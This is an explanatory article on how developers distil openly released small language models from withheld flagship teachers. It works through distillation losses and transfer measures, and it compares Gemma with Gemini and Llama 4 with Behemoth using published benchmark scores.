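# Distilling openly released small models from a withheld flagship teacher

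## Releasing a small model and withholding the large one that taught it

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and much cheaper to run. Some AI developers keep their largest model on their own machines and publish smaller models distilled from it that anyone can download. The capabilities the public gains from such a release depend on how much of the large model's ability the small one acquired in training.

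### Weights, tokens and access

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters, that training adjusts. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Google's Gemma 3 models compute about 262,000 scores per step, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, software uses them to pick the next token, and the process repeats.

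Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, defines open weights as trained weights that anyone can download and run. He contrasts open-weight models with ones such as Claude and GPT, which outsiders can use only through an API that sends requests to the developer's machines. Anyone with the weights can read every logit and retrain the model for purposes its developer would refuse.

Developers withhold models to different degrees. Meta launched its strongest model in October 2026 and sells access to it through an API, according to the company's announcement, *Muse Wonder* (2026). Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta is keeping the weights and wants the model to remain proprietary. Meta never released an earlier model, Llama 4 Behemoth, in any form. It abandoned Behemoth because the model performed poorly, according to *llama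 4*, a page of notes on a personal website.

The abilities of a model like Behemoth could reach outsiders only through its published students. Paying customers can already use Muse Wonder's abilities. A published student of such a model would also give outsiders a private copy of some of those abilities, which Meta could not monitor or switch off.

### Why release only the small models

Size is the most practical reason to release the small model rather than the large one. Models with more parameters need more memory, and few people own hardware that can run a flagship. Google designed Gemma 3 for phones, laptops and high-end graphics processors (GPUs). The largest version, with 27 billion parameters, takes up 54 gigabytes in its ordinary format and about 14 after compression. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) puts Behemoth at nearly two trillion parameters, while the compressed Llama 4 Scout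 fits on a single data-centre GPU. The size that counts as small keeps changing, though. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes an open model of 816 billion parameters that runs on two desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each.

Competition gives companies reasons both to release models and to withhold them. A company that lives on API fees and subscriptions would undercut itself by giving its best model away. Meta and Google can cover the costs of AI from advertising, as *Meta Sparks A Price War* points out, so free models threaten them less. Lambert adds that large companies like to "commoditize their complements", which means lowering the price of whatever customers use alongside the product that earns the money. Rivals can also train their own student models on a flagship's answers. Ars Technica's *With new open models,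 Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation.

Developers also cannot recall published weights. A developer who runs a model on its own machines can watch for misuse, tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model, but it can do none of this with copies that other people have downloaded. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* cites the "irreversible nature of weight releases" as a reason for rigorous risk assessment. Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter from its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, promised that the company would be careful about what it opened because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before releasing it.

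Developers do not always withhold a flagship for safety reasons. In April 2025 Meta said it had not released Behemoth because the model was still in training. Partial releases do not always involve distillation either. Meta published Muse Spark Open within days of launching the stronger Muse Wonder, but Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thinks the open model is most likely Muse Spark 1.2, an earlier closed model, with safety training added.

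### How distillation works

The standard account of distillation is *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015). It built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators, who had compressed a group of models into one. Its starting point is that a small model can learn from the probabilities a trained model gives to wrong answers, because their relative sizes show how the trained model generalises. For example, an image classifier may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times higher than its chance of being a carrot.

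The formula that converts logits into probabilities is the softmax. For token i with logit zᵢ, the probability is

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher T flattens the distribution, so that unlikely tokens receive larger shares.

Suppose the training text is "She poured the tea into a mug", and the model must predict the last word. The vocabulary has only four tokens, to keep the arithmetic short. The table gives invented logits for a teacher, the resulting probabilities, and the predictions of two possible students.

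| Token | Hard target | Teacher's logit | Soft target, T = 1 | Soft target, T = 2 | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0 | 5 | 0.705 | 0.538 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| mug | 1 | 4 | 0.259 | 0.326 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| bowl | 0 | 2 | 0.035 | 0.120 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| drawer | 0 | −2 | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

The hard target is the token that comes next, here "mug". Ordinary training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token. Both students gave "mug" 0.30, so both incur a loss of 1.20, even though Student B gave "drawer" a high probability. The soft target is the teacher's whole distribution. At T = 1, Student A's loss against that distribution is 0.76 and Student B's is 3.16. A student trained on the soft target can therefore learn from this one sentence that "cup" was even more likely than "mug", that "bowl" is possible and that "drawer"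 is very unlikely. It would need many more sentences about tea to learn this from hard targets alone.

In symbols, with p for the teacher's probabilities, q for the student's and y for the token that actually follows:

Soft-target loss = −Σᵢ pᵢ(T) · log qᵢ(T)

Hard-target loss = −log q_y(1)

Total loss = α · T² · (soft-target loss) + (1 − α) · (hard-target loss)

The teacher and the student use the same raised temperature in the soft-target loss, and the student returns to T = 1 after training. The weight α sets the balance between the two terms. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with considerably less weight on the hard targets. The factor T² corrects for the way soft-target gradients shrink as the temperature rises. The gradient for each of the student's logits is (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T, and at high temperatures qᵢ − pᵢ also shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T, so the gradient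 scales roughly as 1/T². Without the correction, raising the temperature would let the hard targets dominate training.

Developers and researchers still use this recipe and variants of it. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026), a study of hidden triggers in distilled models, used a temperature of 2 and weighted the two losses equally. Meta varied the weighting while training Llama 4.

In one of the 2015 experiments, Hinton and colleagues trained a student to recognise handwritten digits from a teacher's soft targets, after removing every example of the digit 3 from the student's training images. The student got 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test wrong, mostly because of a single number that biased it against answering "3". After the researchers raised that number to the value that gave the best test result, the student recognised 98.6% of the threes. It had learned the shape of a 3 from the small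 probabilities that the teacher assigned to "3" when shown other digits. This matters for withheld models because it shows that a student can acquire an ability that its own training examples never show, at least when the task is this simple and the teacher's probabilities are available in full.

### Three channels from teacher to student

Google's technical report *Gemma 2* (2024) describes all three of the ways in which a language model can teach another.

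In pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, the smaller Gemma 2 models learned to match the teacher's probability for each possible next token. This requires the teacher's logits or probabilities at every position, although Gemma 3 uses only a sample of them. In practice, getting them means running the teacher oneself. The teacher and student also need a common vocabulary. Even within the Gemma 3 family, *Inherited or Learned?* had to rescale the teacher's probabilities, because the 4-billion-parameter teacher had 64 more output slots than the text vocabulary of the 1-billion-parameter student.

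**Written outputs.** The student trains on the teacher's answers as ordinary text, with each token as a hard target. Google taught Gemma 2 to follow instructions this way, using responses that came mostly from a larger model. The method needs no access to the teacher's internals, so any API customer can attempt it. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026), for example, taught students from the public solution text of two large Chinese models, without using their weights, logits or hidden reasoning.

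**Scores on the student's own text.** The student writes text, and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each token of it. This is usually called on-policy distillation, and Gemma 2's training also included a round of it. It lets the student learn from the situations its own mistakes lead to, which it would never see if it trained only on other people's text. Like the first channel, this one depends on the teacher's probabilities. An outsider whose API returns only text could ask the teacher to grade the student's work in words, but that is a much coarser signal.

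A developer that distils its own flagship can therefore use every channel, while a competitor working through an API is usually limited to written outputs, so evidence from API-based distillation may understate what the developer's own student model can receive from the teacher.

### Two measures of transfer

The simplest way to express what a student has is to compare its test score with the teacher's:

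Retention ratio = student's score / teacher's score

The retention ratio, which is the student's score divided by the teacher's, describes the released model well enough but is a poor measure of what distillation contributed. If the teacher scores 80 on a test, and the distilled student and a small model trained without a teacher both score 72, the student's retention ratio is 90% even though distillation contributed nothing. If the test is multiple-choice with four options, random guessing would score 25 and so "retain" 31% of this teacher's ability.

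The second measure corrects for this by bringing in the undistilled model:

Share of the gap closed = (student's score − undistilled score) / (teacher's score − undistilled score)

In the invented case, the share is 0/8, or 0%. If the student had scored 76, the share would have been 4/8, or 50%, while the retention ratio would have risen only from 90% to 95%.

A speech-recognition experiment by Hinton and colleagues shows the same pattern. The teacher, which averaged the predictions of ten models, classified 61.1% of short slices of sound correctly. The distilled student scored 60.8%, and an undistilled model of the same size scored 58.9%. The student's retention ratio is 99.5%, but the undistilled model's is already 96.4%, so most of the student's ratio is not due to distillation. The share of the gap closed, which is 86%, does reflect the effect of distillation.

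The second measure also has weaknesses. It becomes erratic when the teacher and the undistilled model score nearly alike. In the same experiment, their word error rates were 10.7% and 10.9%, so rounding alone could change the result considerably. The measure also requires a fair comparison model, one of the same size as the student, trained on the same data and for as long. In the 2015 digit experiments, the teacher made 67 errors, the distilled student 74 and the undistilled network 146, which gives a share of 91%. But the undistilled network was trained without the standard protections against overfitting used for the teacher. A better-trained network would probably have made fewer errors, leaving a smaller improvement to attribute to distillation.

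Even a genuine gain need not depend on having a strong teacher. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) reports the scores of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, before and after training on solutions written by other models. The score rose from 38.1 to 53.4 with a 120-billion-parameter teacher. It rose to 51.8 with an 8-billion-parameter teacher and the same questions, about nine-tenths of the improvement. Much of the gain was evidently available from a far smaller model. Some of it may have come just from practice in setting out an answer, since the student had not yet been trained to follow instructions.

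The evidence on withheld models therefore has to settle how much of the teacher's lead its students acquire, on which abilities, and how much of that they could have got without it. Three cases supply most of the material:

- Google keeps the weights of its Gemini models private and publishes the Gemma family, whose third generation it trained entirely with distillation.
- Meta used Behemoth, which it never released, to teach the Llama 4 models that it did.
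- DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published both its reasoning model R1 and a set of small students trained on about 800,000 samples prepared with R1, so anyone can test the teacher and the students side by side.

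## Google's reports on Gemma and Gemini

Google's open Gemma models are the counterparts of its withheld Gemini models. *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026) puts Gemma downloads at more than a billion by August 2026. Google has released a technical report on each generation of Gemma. The reports on Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 contain training methods and experiments on distillation, while the report on Gemma 4 has much less on either.

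### What Google disclosed about each generation

Google turned to distillation for Gemma 2 because longer training was barely improving small models. In *Gemma 2*, the Gemma team estimated that the latest small models needed up to 15 trillion tokens to improve the state of the art by less than 1–2%. To get more out of each token, the team trained models to match a teacher's probabilities for the next token instead of the actual next token. It pre-trained the models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters (2B and 9B) this way, hoping to simulate training on more text than was available. It trained the 27B model on 13 trillion tokens without distillation.

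Gemma 2's loss formula contains only the soft-target loss, with no raised temperature, so it matches Hinton and colleagues' recipe with α and T both equal to 1. The actual next word in the text affects the student only as context for later predictions.

Google distilled all four sizes of Gemma 3, which came out in March 2025. Gemma 4 followed on April 2, 2026 (Seroter, 2026), and Google added a 12B model in June (*Introducing Gemma 4 12B*). The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) never mentions distillation or a teacher. It states only that pre-training and post-training were similar to those of Gemma 3. Since Google distilled every Gemma 3 model, "similar" probably includes distillation, but that is an inference. However, the report also describes the 12B model as trained "from scratch", which in *Gemma 2* meant without distillation. Here the phrase more likely refers to the model's new design,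 which handles images and sound without separate encoders.

| | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes | 2B, 9B, 27B | 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 2.3B, 4.5B, 12B, 26B, 31B |
| Distilled in pre-training | 2B and 9B | All | Not stated |
| Pre-training tokens, smallest to largest model | 2, 8 and 13 trillion | 2, 4, 12 and 14 trillion | Not stated |
| Teacher's signal at each position | Its distribution over next tokens | 256 sampled tokens | Not stated |
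| Teaching after pre-training | A larger model's answers, and its scores on the student's text | Distillation from a "large IT teacher" | "Similar" to Gemma 3, plus a thinking mode |
| Name of the teacher | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Google does not name the teacher for any generation, so nobody outside the company can be sure that a Gemini model taught Gemma. The Gemma 2 team mentioned a "target distillation from 27B to 9B", which suggests a pre-training teacher with 27 billion parameters. That could have been Gemma 2 27B, whose weights Google published. If so, the 9B model learned nothing from a withheld model during pre-training. The answers used for fine-tuning came from "a larger model", and since Google fine-tuned the 27B model too, that teacher presumably had more than 27 billion parameters.

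The case that the teacher was a withheld model is stronger for Gemma 3. Its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, is the one Google built for Gemini 2.0, and it differs from Gemma 2's. Gemma 2 27B would have been hard to use as a teacher because the two models don't share a vocabulary. Google had also released no Gemma model larger than 27B, and a "large" teacher for a 27B student was probably larger than the student. An unreleased Gemini model fits both facts.

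Google's launch announcement, *Gemma 4*, describes the models as built from the same "research and technology" as Gemini 3, and Google DeepMind's *Gemma* page has a similar line about Gemini in general. This marketing language could describe either a model distilled from Gemini 3 or one that shares only its code, data and methods.

### Training on 256 tokens out of 262,000

For each token of training text, Google used only a sample of the Gemma 3 teacher's probabilities. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* sets out the procedure in three sentences, which amount to these steps:

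1. The teacher reads the text up to some position and computes a probability for every possible next token.
2. The training software draws 256 tokens at random, favouring those to which the teacher gave more probability.
3. It sets the target for all the other tokens to zero.
4. It divides the 256 remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they again add up to one. This is called renormalising.
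5. It computes the cross-entropy between this target and the student's probabilities, which is the soft-target loss, and adjusts the student's weights to reduce it.

In the example sentence about the tea, the vocabulary again has four tokens. The software draws two different ones, "cup" and "mug", whose probabilities sum to 0.964.

| Token | Teacher's probability | After zeroing | Final target | Student A | Student B |
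|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.705 | 0.705 | 0.731 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| mug | 0.259 | 0.259 | 0.269 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| bowl | 0.035 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| drawer | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

Student A's loss is −(0.731 × log 0.60 + 0.269 × log 0.30), or 0.70. Student B's is 3.18. With the full distribution, the losses were 0.76 and 3.16. The sample therefore preserves nearly all of the difference between a good student and a bad one, but it loses the information that "bowl" is a plausible word and "drawer" is not.

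The target would be worse if the software drew "cup" and "bowl". Their targets would be 0.953 and 0.047, and "mug" would get zero even though it is the word in the text. With two draws from these four tokens, this would happen about 11% of the time. With 256 draws, the sample will usually contain every token with a substantial probability, so such omissions matter much less. Drawing at random also has an advantage over keeping the 256 most likely tokens, because an unlikely token still enters the target occasionally, and over trillions of positions the student gets some evidence about it.

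Sampling 256 values per position cuts the teacher's signal to about a thousandth of its full size. Over the 14 trillion tokens of the 27B model's pre-training, that would still come to about 3.6 quadrillion numbers from the teacher.

### The instruction-tuned teacher

After pre-training, a model continues the text it receives, so it may follow a question with more questions. Developers turn it into an assistant in post-training. Gemma 3's post-training began with more distillation, from what Google calls a "large IT teacher". IT stands for instruction-tuned, meaning the teacher had already been trained to answer requests.

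In pre-training, the teacher's probabilities show the student how text of every kind tends to continue. From an instruction-tuned teacher, the student can learn how an assistant replies, including how it lays out a calculation, how long its answers are and when it refuses. Google gives few details about distillation in post-training. It calls the method an improved version of knowledge distillation and cites three earlier papers. One covers on-policy distillation, so the teacher may well have scored text that the student had written. Google does not say whether the same model also taught Gemma 3 in pre-training.

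After this, Google trained the students by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and is trained to make high-reward answers more likely. Some rewards came from models trained on human ratings. Others came from running the student's code or comparing its math answers with known solutions. A student can surpass its teacher this way because the reward depends on whether its answer is right, even if the teacher would have answered differently.

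Google also filtered the post-training data to remove examples containing unsafe outputs, certain personal information, or "mistaken self-identification", in which a model misstates what it is. A developer that distils its own flagship can therefore choose which of the teacher's behaviours to pass on, as far as its filters can detect them.

### Google's experiments on distillation

The reports include several ablations, experiments that change one part of the training and keep the rest the same. These are the best evidence Google has published on what distillation adds, though the models tested are smaller than most of those Google released.

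The main experiment in *Gemma 2* compared two 2B models, each trained on 500 billion tokens, one on ordinary text and the other on the probabilities of a 7B teacher. The distilled model averaged 67.7 on three benchmarks, well above the undistilled model's 60.3. The team chose a 7B teacher to keep roughly the ratio of teacher size to student size it planned for its real models.

The result has limits. Google did not publish the 7B teacher's score on the three benchmarks, so it is unknown how much of the gap between student and teacher distillation closed. The two runs used the same number of tokens, but the distilled run used more computing power because it also had to run the teacher. Google trained the released 2B model on four times as many tokens, and over a run that long the undistilled model might have caught up somewhat, or the distilled one might have pulled further ahead.

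In a companion experiment, the benefit of distillation held up as the student grew. With the same 7B teacher, distillation reduced perplexity from 23 to 21 for a model with 200 million parameters, from 19 to 17 for one with 400 million, and from 17 to 15 for one with a billion. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The distilled model with 400 million parameters did as well as the undistilled one with a billion, so distillation improved perplexity about as much as making the model two and a half times larger. This estimate is rough because the published perplexities are whole numbers.

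The released Gemma 2 2B averaged 48.7 over 17 benchmarks, against 44.2 for the undistilled Gemma 1 2B, despite training on 2 trillion tokens instead of 3 trillion. The team wrote that this "confirms" the value of distillation, but it is weaker evidence than the ablation because Google also changed the model's architecture between the two generations. The gains were uneven, with the score on GSM8K, the school math test, rising from 15.1 to 24.3 while the score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 22.0 to 20.1.

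For Gemma 3, Google tested how the size of the teacher affects a small student. Researchers have often found that a small student does better with a smaller teacher, an effect known as the capacity gap. The Gemma team suspected that this was because the experiments were short. A weak teacher's blurrier probabilities can act as regularisation, which keeps a student from fitting its training data too closely, and in a short run this might outweigh the better information from a strong teacher. The team trained a student with a small teacher and with a large one, for various lengths of time, and compared perplexities.

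The small teacher was better in short runs and the large one in long runs. The report identifies the teachers only as small and large, which makes it hard to predict how long a run must be for the large teacher to be better with other models. But developers train the models they release for a very long time, so Google's result is a reason for a company with a flagship on its own machines to use it as the teacher, since it is the largest one available.

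### Gemma 3 27B beside Gemini 2.0 Pro

None of these experiments involves a released Gemma model and its actual teacher. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* comes closest, with a table of scores for Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and several Gemini models. Gemini 2.0 Pro, the strongest Gemini model in the table, can serve as a proxy for the unnamed teacher. Gemma 2 27B can serve as a rough baseline, since Google pre-trained it without distillation and it is the same size as Gemma 3 27B. The last two columns below are calculated from the published scores.

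| Test | What it tests | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.0 Pro | Retention ratio | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 55.6 | 89.0 | 91.8 | 97% | 92% |
| HiddenMath | Mathematics, unpublished problems | 14.8 | 60.3 | 65.2 | 92% | 90% |
| FACTS Grounding | Answers faithful to a given document | 62.4 | 74.9 | 82.8 | 90% | 61% |
| Bird-SQL | Database queries | 46.7 | 54.4 | 59.3 | 92% | 61% |
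| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 20.4 | 29.7 | 36.0 | 83% | 60% |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic subjects | 56.9 | 67.5 | 79.1 | 85% | 48% |
| Global MMLU-Lite | Academic subjects, many languages | 68.6 | 75.1 | 86.5 | 87% | 36% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 34.3 | 42.4 | 64.7 | 66% | 27% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 9.2 | 10.0 | 44.3 | 23% | 2% |

Gemma 3 27B nearly caught up with Gemini 2.0 Pro in mathematics but made almost no progress towards it in recalling facts. Its progress in programming and work with documents was in between. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, which require both specialist knowledge and reasoning, its progress was much closer to that in factual recall than to that in mathematics. The title of *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) describes the same contrast.

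The two measures differ most clearly where the baseline was already high. On Global MMLU-Lite, Gemma 3 27B has 87% of Gemini's score, but Gemma 2 27B already had 79%, so Gemma 3 closed only about a third of the remaining gap to Gemini. On GPQA Diamond, whose questions have four options, guessing would earn 39% of Gemini's score.

Factual knowledge may lag behind because a small model lacks room for the rarer facts that a large one stores, whichever model it is distilled from. On SimpleQA, the Gemma 2 models scored 2.8, 5.3 and 9.2, from smallest to largest, and the Gemma 3 models 2.2, 4.0, 6.3 and 10.0. These scores rise with the number of parameters and hardly depend on the generation. On MATH, by contrast, Gemma 3 4B scored 75.6, 20 points more than Gemma 2 27B, a model almost seven times its size. Distilled models do still learn some facts. On TriviaQA, an easier set of factual questions,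 Gemma 2 2B scored 60.4 and its undistilled predecessor 53.2.

Gemma 3 27B came closer to Gemini 2.0 Pro in user votes than it did on SimpleQA. In Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, Gemma 3 27B had a preliminary rating of 1338, against 1380 for Gemini 2.0 Pro and 1220 for Gemma 2 27B. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 42-point lead means users would prefer Gemini's answer about 56% of the time. Users judge style and clarity as well as correctness, and few of them ask the obscure questions on which Gemma is weakest.

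The shares in the table cannot be attributed to distillation alone, because Google changed much more than the teacher between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. It trained on slightly more tokens, added images and more languages to the training data, and changed the architecture. It also adopted a new post-training recipe, which it credits with much of the improvement in mathematics. That recipe combined distillation with rewards for correct solutions to math problems. Google published no breakdown of the gains, so the rewards could account for much of the 92% on MATH.

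Google fine-tuned the baseline, Gemma 2 27B, on a larger model's answers, so it had already gained something from a teacher. That would make the shares understate the effect of distillation, while the other changes would make them overstate it. The published scores aren't enough to tell which error is larger. A second Gemma 3 27B trained without a teacher would settle the question, but Google has not published one.

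The shares fall in the same order when either of two other Gemini models stands in for the teacher, so the contrast between mathematics and facts does not depend on guessing the teacher correctly. Against Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older flagship, the shares are 108% on MATH (where Gemma 3 27B outscored it), 56% on MMLU-Pro, 33% on GPQA Diamond and 5% on SimpleQA. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, a faster and cheaper model, they are 95%, 51%, 31% and 4%.

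### Gemma 4 31B beside Gemini 3

Google still builds new open models on Gemma 4. One is CellGemma, which predicts how cells respond to drugs, as Razzaq (2026) reported in December in *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response*. The closest comparison for Gemma 4 is Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, less than five months before Gemma 4. Scores for both models come from Google. The Gemini 3 Pro scores appear in Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, except for the score on MMMLU, a multilingual test of academic subjects, which comes from a table relayed by Digital Applied's *Google Gemini 3.1 Pro*. The share in the last column uses Gemma 3 27B as its starting point.

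| Test | What it tests | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B | Gemini 3 Pro | Retention ratio | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMLU | Academic subjects, many languages | 70.7 | 88.4 | 91.8 | 96% | 84% |
| MMMU-Pro | Questions about images | 49.7 | 76.9 | 81.0 | 95% | 87% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.4 | 84.3 | 91.9 | 92% | 85% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard expert questions | Not given | 19.5 | 37.5 | 52% | – |

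The open model's gap to Google's flagship on GPQA Diamond has narrowed from 22 points to fewer than 8. Independent tests broadly agree with Google's figures. The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 is now available with Apache 2.0 licensing* reported that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis measured Gemma 4 31B at 85.7% on GPQA Diamond, and Artificial Analysis (2025) gave Gemini 3 Pro 37% on Humanity's Last Exam. Google had improved its flagship again by the time Gemma 4 came out. Against the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 94.3 on GPQA Diamond and 44.4 on Humanity's Last Exam, the share on GPQA Diamond is 81% and the retention ratio on Humanity's Last Exam is 44%.

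These shares are even less informative about distillation than those for Gemma 3. The baseline, Gemma 3 27B, is itself a distilled model, so the shares measure progress from one generation to the next. Gemma 4 also has a thinking mode, which Gemma 3 lacked, in which it writes a reasoning trace before it answers. On AIME 2026, a math competition, Gemma 3 27B scored 20.8 and Gemma 4 31B scored 89.2. Google has not disclosed whether a Gemini model wrote any of the reasoning it used to train Gemma 4.

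The gap narrows on GPQA Diamond partly because Gemini 3 Pro scores above 90%, which leaves little room for a larger lead. Humanity's Last Exam leaves far more room, and Gemma 4 31B scores about half as high as Gemini 3 Pro on it.

Size also matters much more on Humanity's Last Exam than on GPQA Diamond, which is easier. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, the 12B model gets 93% of the 31B model's score on GPQA Diamond (78.8 against 84.3) but only 27% of its score on Humanity's Last Exam (5.2 against 19.5). Access to a search engine nearly doubled the 26B model's score on that exam, from 8.7 to 17.2. The smaller models probably do badly partly because they lack knowledge that a search can supply.

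On narrower tasks, an open model may nearly match the flagship. In *The milestone of Gemma 4*, Sloan (2026) scored several models on reading handwriting and locating blocks of text on a page. He found Gemma 4 31B as good as Gemini 3 Flash and nearly as good as Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is one user's test of one application, but many people would otherwise have paid Google for this kind of task.

The scores omit factual recall, the ability on which Gemma 3 was furthest behind. Google reported 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of the factual test, but published no result for Gemma 4 on either version. Google's reports therefore don't show whether its open models still fall so far behind its flagships in recalling facts.

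## Meta's account of Llama 4 and Behemoth

Unlike Google with Gemma, Meta named the teacher of its Llama 4 models. In April 2025 it published the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout and said it had distilled both from Llama 4 Behemoth, whose weights it did not release. It also published test scores for all three, so outsiders can compare the students with the teacher Meta named rather than with a likely one. Meta described the training in only a few sentences of its launch announcement.

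### Active and total parameters

All three are mixture-of-experts models. Some of their layers contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and the model sends each token to only a few of them. The total number of parameters determines how much memory the model needs, while the number that process any one token, called active parameters, largely determines how much computation it needs.

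| | Behemoth | Maverick | Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 288 billion | 17 billion | 17 billion |
| Total parameters | Nearly 2 trillion | 400 billion | 109 billion |
| Experts | 16 | 128 | 16 |
| Pre-training tokens | Over 30 trillion in the data mixture | About 22 trillion | About 40 trillion |
| Pre-training GPU-hours | Not stated | 2.38 million | 5.0 million |
| Weights | Never released | Open | Open |

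Behemoth does about 17 times as much computing per token as either student but has only about five times as many parameters as Maverick. Maverick is small only compared with Behemoth; Hugging Face (2025), where Meta distributes the weights, gave instructions for running Maverick on a machine with eight data-centre GPUs.

### Reusing Behemoth's training passes

Developers usually finish training a teacher before they distil it. Meta "codistilled" Maverick, which means that it collected the teacher's targets while Behemoth was itself in pre-training. The announcement implies roughly this procedure:

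1. Behemoth reads a passage of its own training text and computes probabilities for each next token. This is the forward pass, which every model in training has to make.
2. Behemoth learns from its errors in a backward pass, which adjusts its weights.
3. Meta keeps the probabilities from the forward pass and uses them as soft targets when Maverick trains on the same passage.
4. Where Maverick's training data includes text that Behemoth did not process in this way, Meta runs Behemoth over it just to produce targets.

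Meta wrote that reused passes covered "the majority" of the student's data. It did not give the exact share or say how many of Behemoth's probabilities it stored for each token.

This saves so much computation because, as a rule of thumb, a forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, and a full training step, forward and backward, takes about six.

Behemoth's forward pass: 2 × 288 billion = 576 billion operations per token

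Maverick's training step: 6 × 17 billion = 102 billion operations per token

Running Behemoth on a token therefore takes more than five times as much computation as training Maverick on it. Separate passes over all 22 trillion of Maverick's tokens would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. That is about 9 million GPU-hours at the speed Meta reported for Behemoth's pre-training, 390 trillion operations per second on each GPU. According to the model cards, the fact sheets Meta published with the weights, all of Maverick's pre-training took 2.38 million GPU-hours. If a tenth of the data had needed separate passes, they would have added about 0.9 million GPU-hours.

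The drawback of this saving is that a teacher still in training gives poor targets at first and better ones later, whereas a finished teacher's targets are equally good for every passage. Meta did not disclose whether it discarded Behemoth's early targets or ran those passages again.

### A loss with changing weights

Meta trained Maverick on both soft and hard targets, with a loss function that "dynamically weights" the two over the course of training. It published no formula. The following is an illustration only, with invented numbers, based on the standard distillation loss at a temperature of 1:

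Loss at step t = α(t) · (soft-target loss) + (1 − α(t)) · (hard-target loss)

α(t) = 0.8 − 0.6 · t/N

Here N is the total number of training steps, so the weight on the soft targets falls steadily from 0.8 to 0.2. In the earlier example about the tea, both students had a hard-target loss of 1.20. Student A, whose other guesses were sensible, had a soft-target loss of 0.76, and Student B, who favoured "drawer", had one of 3.16. The same predictions would incur these losses at different points in training:

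| Point in training | α | Student A's loss | Student B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.8 | 0.85 | 2.77 |
| Halfway | 0.5 | 0.98 | 2.18 |
| End | 0.2 | 1.11 | 1.59 |

Under this schedule the student goes from mostly imitating the teacher to mostly learning from the text itself. Meta's weights may have moved the other way, which would make sense if Behemoth's targets improved as it trained. "Dynamically" could also mean the weight depended on something measured during training, such as how well Behemoth predicted a given passage.

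Meta has since published the schedule for another student in *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), its report on an open 30-billion-parameter model distilled from its flagship, Muse Spark. Meta again collected the targets during the teacher's pre-training, storing the 256 highest logits at each position. Muse Glimmer trained only on soft targets (α = 1) for the first 95% of pre-training and only on hard targets (α = 0) for the last 5%. The report contrasts this schedule with Llama 4's continuous blending of soft and hard targets.

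The final 5% was meant to correct a bias. The vocabulary has about 202,000 tokens, and a student that receives only the top 256 gets no information from the teacher about the rest. Google's random draws for Gemma 3 largely avoid this bias. Whether Maverick's soft targets had it depends on how much of Behemoth's output Meta kept.

### The evidence on Scout

Meta wrote that both released models were "our best yet thanks to distillation from Llama 4 Behemoth", but its description of codistillation mentions only Maverick. Hugging Face's guide to the release, prepared with Meta's help, also lists codistillation only for Maverick.

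News reports at the time disagreed about which models Meta distilled. *Meta releases Llama 4 models, claiming superior performance* reports that Meta distilled both models from Behemoth, while *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* describes only Maverick as codistilled and lists other teachers as undisclosed. Both could be interpretations of the same announcement, so neither adds much to it.

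The model cards do not seem to settle the matter. An independent survey of the public documents, *The Llama 4 Herd: Architecture, Training, Evaluation, and Deployment Notes* (2026), takes the token counts, training times and scores from the cards but cites only the announcement for codistillation.

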